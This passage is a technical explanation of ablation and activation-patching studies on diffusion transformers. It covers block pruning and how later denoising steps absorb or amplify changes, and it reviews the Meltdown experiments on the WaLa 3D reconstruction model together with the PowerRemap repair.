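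The other possible explanation is that some pruned networks recover better than others with further training. TinyFusion, a method for removing blocks from diffusion transformers, is based on the idea that a small loss just after pruning is a poor guide to this recovery. Scoring the pruned networks before retraining would separate the two explanations. If a network already scored poorly at that stage, that would suggest the blocks had compensated for one another. If it scored well before retraining but poorly afterwards, that would suggest weak recovery.

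Recovery also depends on the training method. The model with blocks chosen by hand had an FID of 22.97 after ordinary retraining. This improved to 16.83 when Kim and colleagues also trained the model to imitate the original network's outputs and internal features, a technique called distillation. If a pruned model fails to recover, the cause may be the retraining rather than the missing blocks.

Developers later removed layers from SDXL in similar ways. For two of the resulting models, SSD-1B and Segmind-Vega, people judged which layers were unimportant. *LAPTOP-Diff* (2024) argues that choosing layers by hand rarely finds the best combination, and proposes an automatic search instead.

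### What the later denoising steps do to a change

These deletions apply at every denoising step, so they can't show when a block matters. Removing a block at a single step can help show whether it matters at that step, but the result depends on how the remaining steps affect the change.

Let $\eta_t$ be the change that an ablation at step $t$ makes to the next noisy image, $x_{t-1}$. If the change is small, each later step acts on it approximately like multiplication by a matrix $J$, and the finished image changes by

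$$\delta_0 \approx J_1 J_2 \cdots J_{t-1}\,\eta_t$$

If a change halves at each of the seven remaining steps, it shrinks to less than 1% of its original size. If it instead grows by half at each step, it ends up 17 times as large. The same network can do both, because $J$ may shrink a change in one direction and enlarge it in another.

A researcher should measure the backbone's prediction immediately after the ablation as well as the finished picture. If the prediction changes greatly but the picture doesn't, the block was active and later steps corrected the change. If a barely visible change in the prediction leads to a very different picture, later steps amplified it, and the size of the final difference is a poor measure of how much the block contributed at that step.

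The choice of steps also determines which properties of the picture a test can reveal. In *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026) trained a language model to answer questions about the finished picture from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's activations at steps 6, 13 and 21 of 28. Its answers about layout, lighting and viewpoint improved little after step 6, which suggests that the network had largely determined these by then. Answers about textures, clothing and colours improved much more. Answers about the number of objects improved mostly between steps 13 and 21.

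An ablation that begins at step 13, like the late pruning of heads in Qwen-Image, may therefore miss a block's effect on the layout. The timing of the answers is only a guide, because the generator may not use the information that a language model can read from the activations. Yamamoto and colleagues also ranked the generator's components by their estimated contribution to particular attributes. The ranking differed substantially between attributes, which a block's average importance can hide.

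### One block at one step

In *Meltdown*, Plattner, Paischer and colleagues (2026) tested single blocks at single denoising steps in WaLa, a diffusion transformer that reconstructs a 3D surface from a small number of points on it. WaLa's backbone has 32 blocks and runs for 8 denoising steps. Moving the points very slightly along the surface can break the output into more than a hundred separate pieces, a failure they call Meltdown. An adversarial search found movements that cause this failure for 89.9% of 1,030 scanned household objects.

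The main experiment used 400 points on a sphere. One arrangement gave an intact sphere (the healthy run), and another gave about 140 fragments (the failing run). The researchers recorded the activations from the healthy run, then repeated the failing run, each time replacing one activation, in one block and at one step, with its healthy value. They counted a rescue if the output became a single connected surface. Testing 19 activations in each of 256 combinations of block and step took 4,864 runs per seed, and they used three seeds.

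Two of the 19 activations are the whole residual stream entering or leaving the block. The other 17 are inside the block, and replacing one of them rescued the shape in only 8 of the 256 combinations.

| Block (numbered 0 to 31) | Denoising step | What they replaced | Rescued shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | First | Output of cross-attention | As good as the healthy one |
| 0 | Second to sixth | Activations on the path through the MLP | Connected, but less regular |
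| 31 | Sixth and seventh | Activations on the path through the MLP | Connected, but less regular |

The blocks receive information about the input points through cross-attention. Of the 256 cross-attention outputs, only the one from block 4 at the first step rescued the shape.

Plattner and colleagues controlled for the size of the change, which the studies of massive activations did not do. They restored the healthy values of this output only along the 20 directions in which it differed most between the two runs, and all 100 seeds produced an intact sphere. In another 2,800 runs, they tried changes of the same size in random other directions, random noise of that size, and a uniform shrinking of the output, and none produced an intact sphere. The effect therefore depends on the direction of the change.

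#### Absorbing and enlarging the disturbance

They also ran the scan in reverse, putting values from the failing run into a healthy one. The results for block 4 at the first step are revealing:

| What they exchanged | Healthy value in a failing run | Failing value in a healthy run |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream entering the block | Rescued | No lasting harm |
| Output of cross-attention | Rescued | No lasting harm |
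| Residual stream leaving the block | Rescued | Worse shape |

The cross-attention output is enough to prevent the failure but not to cause it. Plattner and colleagues explain that it doesn't cause the failure because the remaining steps, which still receive the healthy points, pull the shape back towards a sphere. If so, later steps are compensating for the change.

The table also fits a different explanation. The failure may occur only when the stream entering block 4 and the cross-attention output are both disturbed. Repairing either would then prevent it, and disturbing only one would do no harm. The stream leaving the block contains both disturbances, which would explain why it alone damages a healthy run. The scan can't separate the two explanations because it scored finished shapes, but comparing the partly denoised shapes after each step could. If later steps absorb the change, the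 altered run should first move away from the healthy one and then return to it. If the failure requires both disturbances, the altered run should stay close throughout.

Elsewhere, the later steps enlarge small differences. Plattner and colleagues chose an arrangement of points between the healthy and the failing one and started 1,000 runs from different noise. The partly denoised shapes formed one group after the first step, but from the second step on they separated into two, one developing into a sphere and the other into fragments. Near such a split, the same ablation can change the outcome for one seed but not for another. This evidence comes from a single sphere example and a two-dimensional view of a much larger space, so it may not describe other shapes as well.

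### Why the other 248 combinations are not idle

Replacing an activation with its value from another run, like the activation transport described earlier, can't reveal a contribution that is the same in both runs. In WaLa, replacing the outputs of self-attention, where the shape's tokens exchange information, never rescued a failing run or damaged a healthy one. These outputs may differ too little between the runs for the test to detect their role.

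Depth in the network also matters. At the first step, replacing the whole residual stream at any point from the entrance of block 4 onward rescued the shape, but replacing a single component inside blocks 5 to 31 never did. By block 5, the stream already carries the disturbance past each component. Correcting what one component adds leaves the disturbance in the rest of the stream, even if later blocks use every part of the stream.

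The direct evidence is that some combinations failed to rescue the shape but had an effect in another test. For example, in block 31 at the last step, putting healthy values on the MLP path of a failing run did not repair it, but putting failing values on the same path of a healthy run damaged it.

Plattner and colleagues also developed a repair called PowerRemap, which needs no healthy run. It splits an activation into directions, keeps the strongest and shrinks the others. In WaLa they used it so aggressively that a direction 90% as strong as the strongest shrinks to $0.9^{100}$, or about 0.00003, of the strongest. They tried it on the cross-attention and MLP outputs of every block at every step, and it reconnected the shape at four places. One was block 4's cross-attention output at the first step. At the other three, inserting the healthy value had failed:

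- the cross-attention output of block 3 at the first step,
- the MLP output of block 0 at the first step,
- the MLP output of block 0 at the last step, where the repaired shape was less regular.

Substituting something other than healthy values can still change the outcome at the last step, as the third of these places shows. The scan with healthy values had found no rescue from inside any block at that step, which could suggest that it was too late.

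The yes-or-no measure may also hide partial effects. A replacement that reduced 140 fragments to 5 would count as a failure to rescue, just like one that changed nothing. The scan also replaced only one activation at a time, so, as Plattner and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't rule out a cause spread over several components.

### Why ordinary inputs can miss the decisive block

Whether WaLa fails depends strongly on how evenly the points cover the surface. With 400 points on a sphere, none of the 675 runs with the most even arrangements failed, while 762 of the 765 with the most uneven ones did. A researcher who tested only even arrangements would not see the failure, so they could not discover that block 4 can prevent it.

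An ordinary ablation of block 4's cross-attention output would probably look harmless on such inputs. Even in failing runs, setting this output to zero at the first step gives a connected surface, because the points also reach WaLa through 31 other cross-attention layers and through the scales that adjust each block's activations. On the even arrangements the surface is already connected, so removing the output can't improve the score either.

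Adding a few difficult inputs would not help much if the researcher looked only at the average, which can hide them as it hid the rare prompts for lettering. The researcher also needs to separately analyze the inputs that fail.

The effect of removing this output also depends on what else the network can use. Removing it prevents the failure in WaLa but makes it more common in Make-a-Shape, a related model that has only 8 cross-attention layers and lacks WaLa's second route for reading the points. Make-a-Shape fails in the same way as WaLa, and healthy values at block 4 in the first step rescue it too. But when Plattner and colleagues removed nearly all of the output on a difficult arrangement of points, the number of seeds that gave a connected surface fell from 25 to 8 out of 100.
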